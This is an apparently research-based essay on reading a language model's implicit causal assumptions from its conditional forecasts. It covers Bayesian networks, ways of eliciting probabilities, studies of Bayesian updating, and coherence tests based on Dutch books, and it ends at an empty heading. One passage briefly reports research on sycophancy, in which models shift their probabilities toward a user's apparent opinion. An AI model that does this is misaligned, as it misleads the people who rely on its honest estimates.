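# Reading a language model's implicit causal assumptions from its conditional forecasts

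## How conditional forecasts could carry causal assumptions

A conditional forecast is a stated probability that one event will happen given that another does, such as a 60% chance that a region's crops fail if a drought comes. Anyone who gives several such forecasts about related events also takes a position, mostly unstated, on how those events depend on one another. A forecaster who puts crop failure at 60% with a drought and at 10% without one clearly thinks that the two go together, and very likely thinks that droughts ruin crops. The second belief is an implicit causal assumption, a belief about what causes what that the probabilities presuppose but do not state. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will give a probability for almost any future event, and will do so thousands of times. One can therefore ask a model for many related probabilities and try to infer the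 causal assumptions behind them.

### From a causal story to a set of numbers

Three events might happen in a farming region next year: a drought (D), a crop failure (F) and a spike in food prices (S). A marginal probability, such as P(D), is the chance that one event happens, whatever else happens. A joint probability, such as P(D, F), is the chance that two or more events all happen. A conditional probability, such as P(F|D), is the chance that F happens given that D does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard definition, P(F|D) = P(D, F) / P(D), which is the share of the probability of drought that comes from cases where the crops also fail.

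Now suppose a forecaster believes that drought causes crop failure, that crop failure causes price spikes, and that drought has no other route to prices. Five numbers are enough to write this view down:

- P(D) = 0.30
- P(F|D) = 0.60 and P(F|not-D) = 0.10
- P(S|F) = 0.70 and P(S|not-F) = 0.20

Every other probability about the three events follows. To get the marginal probability of crop failure, weight its chance with and without a drought by how likely each case is (the law of total probability), and then do the same for the price spike:

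P(F) = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25

P(S) = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.325

Calculating the chance of a price spike given a drought takes one more step, because the drought affects prices through the harvest. The crops fail with probability 0.60 if there is a drought and 0.10 if there isn't.

P(S|D) = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50

P(S|not-D) = 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.25

So a drought doubles the chance of a price spike, although the forecaster never gave a number that links the two directly.

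### Causal graphs, Bayesian networks and screening off

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. The forecaster's graph here is D → F → S. The missing arrow from D to S matters as much as the two that are there, since it expresses the belief that drought affects prices only by way of the harvest. Add to such a graph a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it), and the result is a Bayesian network, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1985. The five numbers above are exactly the tables that this network needs. Multiplying them along the arrows, P(D) × P(F|D) × P(S|F), gives the probability of each possible combination of events:

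| Drought | Crop failure | Price spike | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.126 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.054 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.024 |
| yes | no | no | 0.096 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.049 |
| no | yes | no | 0.021 |
| no | no | yes | 0.126 |
| no | no | no | 0.504 |

With three events, the network saves little work over filling in the table directly, but the table doubles in size with each added event. For twenty events it has over a million entries, while a simple chain of twenty needs 39 numbers. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, took this difference in size as a hint about how people store knowledge. People can quickly and reliably say how likely a complication is given a disease, but they struggle to judge the chance that many things happen together. Pearl concluded that human knowledge consists of small conditional judgments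 rather than entries in a joint table.

The step that produced P(S|D) = 0.50 assumed that, once one knows what happened to the harvest, the drought makes no further difference to prices. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relationship screening off. B screens off A from C when learning A does not change the probability of C for someone who already knows B. In the table, prices spike in 70% of crop failures both with a drought (0.126 out of 0.180) and without one (0.049 out of 0.070). When the harvest survives, prices spike in 20% of cases, with or without a drought.

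Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* also uses screening off to draw a graph from a distribution. The method adds the variables one at a time, in some chosen order. For each new variable, it finds a smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from all the other earlier ones, and draws arrows from that set to the new variable. In the order D, F, S, crop failure depends on drought, so it gets an arrow from D. The price spike depends on both, but F screens it off from D, so it gets an arrow only from F, and the result is the original graph. Someone has to choose the order, though, and a different order can produce a different graph. People nonetheless tend to agree on which variables are directly connected, and Pearl's explanation is that they all use the same order, from causes to effects.

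### The trace a graph leaves in the forecasts

If drought works only through the harvest, its effect on the probability of a price spike has to equal the product of the two links:

P(S|D) − P(S|not-D) = [P(F|D) − P(F|not-D)] × [P(S|F) − P(S|not-F)]

With the numbers above, 0.25 = 0.50 × 0.50. A second forecaster might think that merchants hoard grain at the first news of a drought, whatever later happens to the crops. This person could agree with the first on all five base numbers and on the overall chance of a price spike, and still put P(S|D) at 0.65 and P(S|not-D) at about 0.19. These figures are arithmetically valid, but the gap between them is 0.46 and the chain requires 0.25, so nobody who believed in the chain could consistently hold them together with the rest. The disagreement about hoarding is therefore visible in the numbers even if neither forecaster mentions it.

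The direction of causation is harder to read from conditional forecasts. From the table, P(D|F) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, so news of a crop failure raises the probability of a drought from 0.30 to 0.72, even though crop failures don't cause droughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C. It also describes two structures that typically produce screening off. One is a chain, as in this example. The other is a common cause, as when a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. For someone who knows the pressure, the barometer adds no information about the storm. A pair of conditional forecasts can therefore show that a forecaster connects two events without showing which one the forecaster takes to be the cause, or whether the forecaster thinks something else causes both.

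### Why try this on a language model

Language models have become good enough at forecasting for their assumptions to matter. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI systems level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

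Even a good forecast doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that gives a price spike a probability of 0.325 might have considered drought and its effect on harvests, or it might have matched how often prices have spiked in the past. Both methods give the same forecast today, but once a drought sets in, the first gives 0.50 and the second still gives 0.325. The model's own explanation may not settle which method it used, because the explanation is also output and may not match the process that produced the forecast. Conditional forecasts have the advantage that one can check them against each other.

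The other motive is that the long-range questions that matter most for decisions cannot be scored for years, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Testing a model on old questions is only a partial substitute. It requires knowing that the answers were not in the model's training data, which outsiders often cannot establish, and some new kinds of event have no suitable past questions. But anyone who has a model's answers can check the same day how they relate to one another. Although this cannot show that a forecast for 2050 is right, it may show what assumptions the forecast rests on, and a reader who knows about grain markets could then judge whether they are sensible.

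### Sixty years of asking people the same thing

Forecasters worked with conditional questions long before language models existed. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, a former doctoral student of Reichenbach's, invented the cross-impact matrix, a grid that records how the occurrence of each future event would change the probability of every other. According to *The shared world model behind every forecast* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, they did this work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the CIA adopted the method within a few years. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that the method was first used in a game called Future, which the two men designed as a promotional gift for an aluminium company. Each card carried an event and its probability, and a twenty-sided die decided whether the event happened. If it did, the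 player turned the card over and followed instructions such as raising the probability of event 12 by 10 percent.

In the serious version, experts first estimate how likely each event is and then answer, for every ordered pair, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" A computer simulates the events in random order many thousands of times, adjusting the odds as it goes, and counts how often each event happens. Analysts can then fix an event as certain and see how the probabilities of the others change. Ten events require 90 conditional judgments and forty require 1,560, and Gordon says that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." He also concedes that nobody had proved conditional judgments to be more accurate than unconditional ones.

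Gordon's sample matrix for the chemical industry shows a subtler difficulty. It gives a sixfold growth in the use of plastics a probability of 0.15 and more government intervention in innovation a probability of 0.20. If the growth in plastics occurs, the probability of intervention rises to 0.30, because of demands for consumer protection and pollution control. If intervention occurs, the probability of the growth in plastics falls to 0.10. These estimates are reasonable as claims about causes, since growth in plastics could lead to regulation that then limits it, but they are inconsistent as conditional probabilities. If one event makes another more likely, the second must also make the first more likely. Gordon tests the 0.30 against the limits set by the two marginal probabilities, and it passes because that test doesn't compare the two directions with each other. Whoever filled in the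 matrix seems to have estimated what each event would cause, when the calculation required estimates of what its occurrence would indicate about the other event. A language model given the same wording could do the same.

Pearl's networks dealt with the arithmetic by changing what the expert supplies. Pearl observed that specifying the probabilities of three overlapping pairs of events normally leads to contradictions, while specifying only two of the pairs leaves many distributions possible. If the expert instead names the direct influences on each event and gives the event's probabilities given only those influences, the probabilities always combine into exactly one distribution. However, the expert must draw the graph before giving any numbers. As FutureSearch notes, both methods were also limited by the hours experts could spend on graphs of a changing world, and a language model largely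 removes that limit.

A more recent proposal, *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025), which grew out of joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, builds a graph from an expert's forecasts. It observes that experts often know a great deal but express it badly as probabilities, while skilled forecasters do well with shallower knowledge. It therefore proposes asking experts for conditional forecasts as well as a single probability. Suppose an expert gives some ultimate event U a 10% chance, then forecasts a related event O, and U with and without O. These further answers might imply a 13% chance of U, for example if the expert puts O at 20%, and U at 45% with O and 5% without it. The expert then asks what O depends on and makes the same kinds of forecasts for it, so the graph grows downwards from U. Each conditional forecast sets one parameter of the expert's initially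 vague model.

Hickman uses mutual information to find the questions worth arguing over. It measures how far the joint probabilities of two events depart from what they would be if the events were independent. In the drought example, crop failure carries about 0.15 bits of information about a price spike and drought about 0.04, so two people who disagree about prices would do better to compare their views on crop failure than on drought. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it does not show which event is the cause. Hickman also does not force the expert's answers to agree with each other. If thinking about O changes the expert's mind about U, Hickman treats that as a sign that O matters.

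Hickman mainly intends the graphs for comparing experts' views. Two experts can use them to see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether it is relevant at all. They may even think in different basic units, so that two questions seem redundant to one expert and separately vital to the other. There is little evidence so far that any of this works. At a 2023 forecasting conference, half the people in a room wrote intermediate questions for hard long-range topics, and the other half judged the questions by forecasting. In what Hickman calls a very small tournament, questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, were judged more informative on average than the human ones. The language model only suggested questions there, so using one in place of the expert would be a further step.

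### Three questions for the method

Anyone who takes that step needs to know first whether the forecasts are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce them all. The drought forecasts are coherent because they all came from one network. A language model asked for each probability separately may give incoherent answers, and then no single graph with one set of tables can account for them exactly.

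Even perfectly coherent probabilities may not determine a causal graph. The reversed chain S → F → D has the same screening-off pattern as D → F → S and, with suitable probability tables, reproduces all eight probabilities above. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. A conditional forecast alone also doesn't show whether the forecaster had in mind learning that the crops failed or an intervention that made them fail.

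Finally, the graph may describe only the model's answers, and not how it computes them. In *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry written in 1997, Pearl (2011) calls a Bayesian network "a model of the environment" and contrasts it with a model of the reasoning process. The person who invented the drought example computed P(S|D) by way of the harvest. A language model could return the same 0.50 because its internal computation also passes through something that represents the harvest, or because its training text contained many sentences about droughts and expensive bread. Nobody could tell which from the number alone.

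## Ways of asking a language model for a conditional probability

A language model's conditional forecast depends partly on how someone asks for it. They have to choose which of the model's outputs to treat as a probability and how to tell the model about the condition. Either choice can change the number without giving the model any new information about the events being forecast.

### Stated, token-based and sampled probabilities

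The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, as one would ask a person. The prompt (the text the model receives) describes the farming region and asks how likely a spike in food prices is next year. The model writes "30%", which is called a stated probability.

Another method calculates the forecast from the model's token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. If the prompt calls for a one-word answer on whether prices will spike, one can look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose they are 0.24 and 0.56, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other openings such as "Probably". The token-based probability of a price spike is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30.

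A sampled probability is the frequency of an answer over many runs. The model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce "Yes" in one run and "No" in the next. If 30 of 100 runs produce "Yes", the sampled probability is 0.30. For one-word answers, this estimates the token-based probability, which is useful when the developer doesn't release the token probabilities. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the frequency also reflects how often its reasoning leads to each answer.

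Each run should start in a fresh context, without the model's earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous sequence. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers taken from separate runs mostly removed the drift.

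### Why token probabilities may not describe events

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the probability of a token should not be read as the probability of an event. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a sentence about a toss should match how often writers put "heads" in such sentences, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. A model that predicts the toss as accurately as possible should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" in 60% of runs is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model should output 0.60 only if the prompt asks for the probability itself.

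Both unwanted habits come from training. Models first learn to match the text that people write, and people leave out what is obvious. Models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Later training rewards single good answers, and a model gets the most reward by always giving the best one, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. A model asked about a spike in food prices could therefore put 95% on the token "No" and also state a probability of 30% without contradicting itself, because the 95% is the chance that it will answer "No" and the 30% is its estimate of the chance of a spike. For this reason, Wagner and Abend think that many reports of overconfident models, in which token probabilities exceed the rate of correct answers, compare two quantities that need not match.

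*Express Your Doubts*, in its version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls explicit probabilities the only theoretically sound method. The argument concerns what each method aims at. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated (events given 70% do not happen about 70% of the time), but argue that a better model can fix this with ordinary training. Removing the lean towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require different training text or a different training objective.

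Token probabilities still have some advantages. They aren't rounded to tidy percentages, and they are the natural measurement for a model that has only learned to continue text. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, also shows that they carry information that the stated number misses. One wording of a medical prompt might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while another wording gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for phrases that mean "urgent" is 0.60 both times. Dixon adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then corrects the totals using cases where the right probability is known. In tests on two models with financial text and simulated data, the corrected figures did better than the same models' stated numbers and stayed largely stable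 when the wording changed.

This doesn't really contradict Wagner and Abend, because Dixon also denies that raw token probabilities are event probabilities and treats them as measurements that need calibrating. Conditional forecasts are hard to calibrate because they can only be scored when the condition occurs. For example, a forecast of food prices given a drought can only be scored if there is a drought. Stated probabilities are therefore the sensible default here, and token probabilities are a useful second measurement where a developer reveals them.

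### Three routes to the same conditional

One way to get P(S|D), the probability of a price spike given a drought, is to ask the model, "If there is a drought next year, how likely is a spike in food prices?" Another is to ask for the joint probability of a drought and a price spike and divide it by the probability of a drought, which in the running example gives 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. A third is to state the drought as news in the prompt, such as "A drought has hit the region", and then ask for the probability of a price spike without an "if".

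A Bayesian forecaster has one probability distribution over everything and, on learning that D is true, replaces each probability with the corresponding probability given D. Such a forecaster answers 0.50 on every route, provided that the news is certainly true and tells the forecaster nothing beyond D, which means that D must screen off the news from the price spike.

Real news seldom meets that condition. Journalists write about severe droughts more than mild ones, so a report of a drought is evidence that it is severe, and 0.65 might be a reasonable answer. A model might also doubt the report. If it treats the drought as 90% certain, the answer should be 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. A report also implies that time has passed. If the question is about prices by the end of the year and the drought arrives in October, only a few weeks remain for it to affect them. Finally, the sentence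 comes from a user, whose apparent opinion may sway the model. *BASIL* (2025) studies this tendency to agree, known as sycophancy, by asking models for probabilities before and after new evidence and comparing the change with Bayes' rule.

Dividing the joint probability by P(D) avoids reports altogether, but it magnifies small errors. If the model answers 0.15 for the joint probability and 0.30 for P(D), and each answer is off by 0.05, the result can be anywhere from 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 to 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. The problem is worse for rare conditions. If a model rounds to whole percentages and gives 2% for a drought and 1% for a drought with a price spike, the conditional probability could be anywhere between 0.20 and 1. Asking about joint events can also make the model's other answers less reliable. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that adding such questions to a query about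 stock prices made the forecasts less coherent.

Direct questions keep the date and the background fixed, but a model may estimate what D would cause instead of what D would indicate, as whoever filled in Gordon's matrix seems to have done. Pairing two events in a question may also suggest that they are connected, because people rarely ask about food prices given an event that has nothing to do with food.

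The result also depends on whether the model has to give a probability or judge a sentence true. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses sentences of the form "Given x, P", which it treats as neither true nor false if x is false. In the running example, "Given a drought, prices spike" is true with probability 0.15, false with probability 0.15, and neither with probability 0.70. The conditional probability is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false", 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. Dies and colleagues estimate all three probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models, but their main measure uses the probability of "true" without dividing, because they want cases of "neither" to count against a belief. That suits their aim of measuring how firmly a model holds a belief, but anyone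 who read the undivided number as P(S|D) would get 0.15 instead of 0.50.

### Testing models against Bayes' rule

Whether the news route gives the right answer depends on how well models update, and Bayes' rule provides the standard. The odds of a hypothesis after some evidence should equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a drought, after news of a crop failure:

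P(D|F) / P(not-D|F) = [P(F|D) / P(F|not-D)] × [P(D) / P(not-D)] = (0.60 / 0.10) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 2.57

Odds of 2.57 are the same 0.72 that the table of joint probabilities gave.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this rule on token probabilities. Their hypotheses were alternative endings to a sentence, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author, and the evidence was a further remark, such as a liking for "social observers". They measured the probability of each ending with and without the remark, and the probability of the remark given each ending, using a separate run of the model for each measurement. Across ten categories, such as favourite author, they made 6,460 comparisons between the change in the log odds and the log of the likelihood ratio, which would be equal if the model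 followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

The correlation between the two was positive for every model. It rose from 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. However, all the models always moved too little, which a high correlation does not rule out. The slope for the same Qwen model was 0.48, while a perfect Bayesian's would be 1. At that rate, a forecaster would go from 0.30 to about 0.50 on news of the crop failure, when the right answer is 0.72.

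Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole remark depends heavily on its exact wording, as Wagner and Abend object, and Imran and colleagues found that models' updates fell furthest short on remarks that were improbable as text. The study also covers only models of up to about 15 billion parameters trained only to predict text, so it doesn't show how the far stronger forecasting systems of 2026 behave.

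Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, came closer to real forecasting. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and matched them with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. Each model answered a question twice, first given the date the question was posted, then given the article's date and a short piece of news from it. They compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and three counterparts not trained to do so.

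The stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, counting "unchanged" as a direction, so random guessing would do about as well. The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Asking only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or not at all raised the best score to 49%, which suggests that some of the errors came from turning a sensible judgment into two comparable numbers. Giving the models every article since the question opened, in order, lowered that score to 44%. Token-based confidence did no better than stated probabilities, but this is weak evidence against token probabilities in general, because Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. That average depends more on how predictable the wording was than on how likely the event was.

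They conclude from these results that models respond too weakly to news, but the design makes the size of the problem hard to judge. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't show a move from 60% to 65%, while the scoring counted even tiny moves by the crowd. The crowd had also read everything else that came out between the two dates. The date changed along with the news, so a model that lowered its forecast because a deadline was closer looked the same as one that had misread the article.

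### What reasoning and code change

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating on two tasks where they could compute the Bayesian answer. In the game 20 Questions, a model asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The game has no official probabilities, so they asked the model how likely each answer was for each candidate animal, applied Bayes' rule to those numbers, and compared the result with the model's own updated probabilities. In ProteinWorld, the model identifies an invented protein by choosing experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities of eight protein classes and the exact chances of every experimental result, so there is one correct Bayesian answer. Each test had 40 runs.

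Without reasoning, all five open models were far from the Bayesian answer after a few steps and ended up giving the correct animal or protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian player did. When three of the newer models reasoned first, they came very close to the correct probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian player throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own numbers for up to ten questions.

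A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian player.

Reasoning models can therefore do Bayesian arithmetic well, at least when someone gives them the probabilities they need. A question about drought and food prices doesn't include those probabilities, so the model has to supply its own. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at working out the hidden structure behind a series of observations, but that this improvement did not reliably carry over to their predictions of the outcome. In the running example, a model like this could raise its probability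 of a crop failure on news of a drought but barely change its forecast of food prices. Someone who compared the two forecasts might wrongly conclude that the model assumed no link between harvests and prices.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, that the most Bayesian answer may not be the best forecast. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured the "information processing gap", which they define as the deviation from Bayes' rule. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team calculated the Bayesian answer from the model's own starting probabilities and likelihoods. Some methods came close to that answer, while others followed some learned shortcut and often did better on the task.

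This can happen when the calculation is exact but the inputs are wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 0.50 when asked directly for the probability of a price spike given a drought, but overestimates how often droughts accompany price spikes, putting P(D|S) at 0.80 instead of 0.46. Bayes' rule, applied correctly to its answers, then gives a P(S|D) of 0.63. In ProteinWorld the likelihoods in the prompt are correct by construction, so departing from Bayes' rule can only hurt on average. With real events, a gap between the direct answer and the calculated one shows that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one.

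Asking for likelihoods can still be useful. In *LEAP*, Yufei Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate how likely the evidence would be under each outcome and then combine the estimates. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration over other methods given the same evidence. For a drought (D) and a price spike (S), one can ask for P(D|S) and P(D|not-S), then use Bayes' rule to get a fourth figure for P(S|D) to compare with the others.

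How the prompt presents a fact also affects the forecast. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when they saw a series of coin flips, and that most of their errors came from bad starting probabilities. The flips outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. So a prompt that only states there is a drought could have less effect than one that gives months of rainfall figures, even if both establish the same fact.

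### One question at a time or all at once

An analyst who needs twenty related probabilities can send twenty prompts or ask for all of them in one. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared these approaches on a simpler task. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either in a separate query for each place ("pointwise") or in a single answer ("joint"). In one experiment, they gave the models only two points and the fact that the curve had one of two common shapes, and had them answer 50 times under each condition.

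The joint answers fitted together better because the model took earlier values into account when giving each new one. They were also less faithful to the original points and broke the stated shape more often, since an early mistake affected every later value. Pointwise answers responded more to the prompt. When Lei and Cooper added a warning that the points did not determine the curve, pointwise answers spread out where the curve really was uncertain, but the warning had much less effect on joint answers. These were quick numerical guesses without written reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to how a reasoning model forecasts events. But an early mistake could easily affect a list of probabilities in the same way. A model that starts with a careless P(D) may adjust the rest to match, and the result will look like a settled view of the world. Direct tests are needed to find out whether separate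 or shared sessions give more coherent forecasts.

Lei and Cooper also found that descriptions in the prompt worked like prior beliefs. Predictions improved when the prompt named the right kind of curve and got worse when it named the wrong kind, so a passing remark in a forecasting prompt that food prices are volatile will probably raise P(S). When models received the points one by one, their predictions could also depend on the order, unlike those of the standard statistical method that Lei and Cooper used for comparison. Dixon likewise found that the order of the evidence affected token probabilities.

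### A protocol for eliciting conditionals

An analyst should hold everything except the condition fixed, because many other things can change the model's answer. Every prompt should give the same date, the same background facts in the same order, and the same definitions. For example, each prompt could define a price spike as a rise of at least 20% in the region's food price index between January and December. Web search should be off, or the model may read different articles for different questions. The analyst should first ask for a stated probability to the nearest percentage point, or finer for rare events, and ask each question in a new session.

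The news route needs a control for the date. The analyst asks for P(S) with a January date, with a July date and no news, and with a July date and a report of a drought. The difference between the January answer and the July answer without news is the effect of time passing, and the difference between the two July answers is the effect of the report. The July prompt without news should mention that no rainfall data are available, because a model could otherwise treat the lack of news as evidence that the rains had come. The report should be plain and state the drought's severity in the same words as the direct question.

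Each question also needs several wordings with the same meaning and several runs of each. Asking for P(D), the joint probability, the direct conditional and P(S) after the report, with five wordings and ten runs of each wording, takes 200 queries, or 300 with the two date controls. Repeats matter most for probabilities near the middle of the scale, because *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that a model's repeated judgments of one event vary most there and least near the extremes, as people's do. For the division route, it is better to average the joint probabilities and the values of P(D) separately and then divide once, since a few very small values of P(D) can dominate an average of fifty separate ratios.

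The record should also include the model's version and reasoning setting. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the prevalence of health conditions, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not always help. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so this result is compatible with the large gains in ProteinWorld, where the difficulty was arithmetic.

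The record should keep every answer, to show how much answers vary between runs of the same wording and between different wordings. This variation limits what the answers can reveal about the model's causal assumptions. The two forecasters who disagreed about hoarding differed by only 0.21 in how much a drought raises the chance of a price spike. If wording alone can shift each conditional by 0.10, the measured rise can be off by 0.20, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. Averaging can also hide disagreement between wordings. If half the wordings give 0.25 and half give 0.75, the mean is 0.50, which matches the harvest story even though the model never gave that answer.

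## Testing whether the answers fit a single probability distribution

Suppose a language model, asked in separate sessions, gives a drought a probability of 0.30. It puts the chance of a spike in food prices at 0.50 with a drought, 0.25 without one, and 0.40 overall. None of these answers looks odd, but the law of total probability turns the first three into a value for the fourth:

P(S) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.325

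The stated 0.40 fails this check, so no probability distribution is consistent with all four numbers. Every Bayesian network defines a probability distribution, so no network can reproduce them exactly. An analyst could still draw a graph by ignoring one of the answers, but ignoring a different one might lead to a different graph, so testing for coherence comes before inferring a graph.

Testing for coherence requires more answers than filling in the network's tables. The drought network needs five probabilities, and any five values between 0 and 1 define a valid probability distribution. An analyst who asks only for those five will therefore get a coherent result from any model, even one that answers at random. The analyst can detect incoherence only by asking a sixth question whose answer the first five already determine, such as the overall chance of a price spike.

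### De Finetti's theorem and a Dutch book

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti tied coherence to betting by treating a probability as a price. A forecaster who gives a price spike a 40% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if prices spike. A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at the forecaster's own prices, on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. As *Dutch Books for Language Models* states it, de Finetti's theorem is that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

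A conditional forecast can be treated as a bet that is called off if the condition fails. A ticket on a price spike given a drought costs $50, pays $100 if both happen, and refunds the $50 if there is no drought. A bettor can use the four answers above to sell the forecaster a ticket on a price spike for $40 and buy three others: a spike given a drought for $50, a spike given no drought for $25, and a ticket on the drought itself that costs $7.50 and pays $25.

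| Outcome | Spike (sold) | Spike given drought | Spike given no drought | Drought | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drought, spike | −$60 | +$50 | $0 | +$17.50 | +$7.50 |
| drought, no spike | +$40 | −$50 | $0 | +$17.50 | +$7.50 |
| no drought, spike | −$60 | $0 | +$75 | −$7.50 | +$7.50 |
| no drought, no spike | +$40 | $0 | −$25 | −$7.50 | +$7.50 |

The bettor gains $7.50 in every case, which is the gap between 0.40 and 0.325 on a $100 ticket.

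Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a single distribution produces all the prices, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so none can exist. The proof of the other half is geometric. Each possible outcome corresponds to a list of ones and zeros that records which events happen. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, and they form a solid with flat sides. An incoherent forecast lies outside the solid, beyond at least one of its sides, and the direction perpendicular to that side gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

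When researchers apply this to a language model, the bets are hypothetical. The guaranteed profit measures incoherence, and researchers can calculate it without knowing how any of the events turned out.

### Early results and the pull towards one half

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran an early test of language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, the models separately estimated the probabilities of the single events and of combinations using "and", "or" and "not". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that give zero for any coherent forecaster, such as P(A) + P(B and not-A) − P(A or B).

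The errors followed the same pattern psychologists had found in people. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term were positive, and sums with two extra were higher still. Within each model family, the larger model deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A forecaster imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and then, because N is small, pulls the result towards a prior centred on one half. If the underlying probability is θ and the strength of the prior is β, the average answer is

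(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, that is 0.8 × θ + 0.1. In the drought example, the underlying probabilities are 0.30 for a drought, 0.175 for a price spike without a drought, and 0.475 for at least one of the two. The answers become 0.34, 0.24 and 0.48. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.10, because each answer includes an added 0.1 and there are two answers on one side and one on the other. When both sides have the same number of terms, the additions cancel.

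In this account, the model has a coherent underlying distribution, and the incoherence comes from estimating it with few samples. If so, an analyst could in principle undo the pull and recover the original probabilities. But Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit equally well with a theory that has no prior, in which random noise corrupts the samples. Both theories also imply that a model's answers to the same question should vary. With N = 8 and β = 1, repeated answers about an event with an underlying probability of one half would have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

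### Ten checks on real forecasting questions

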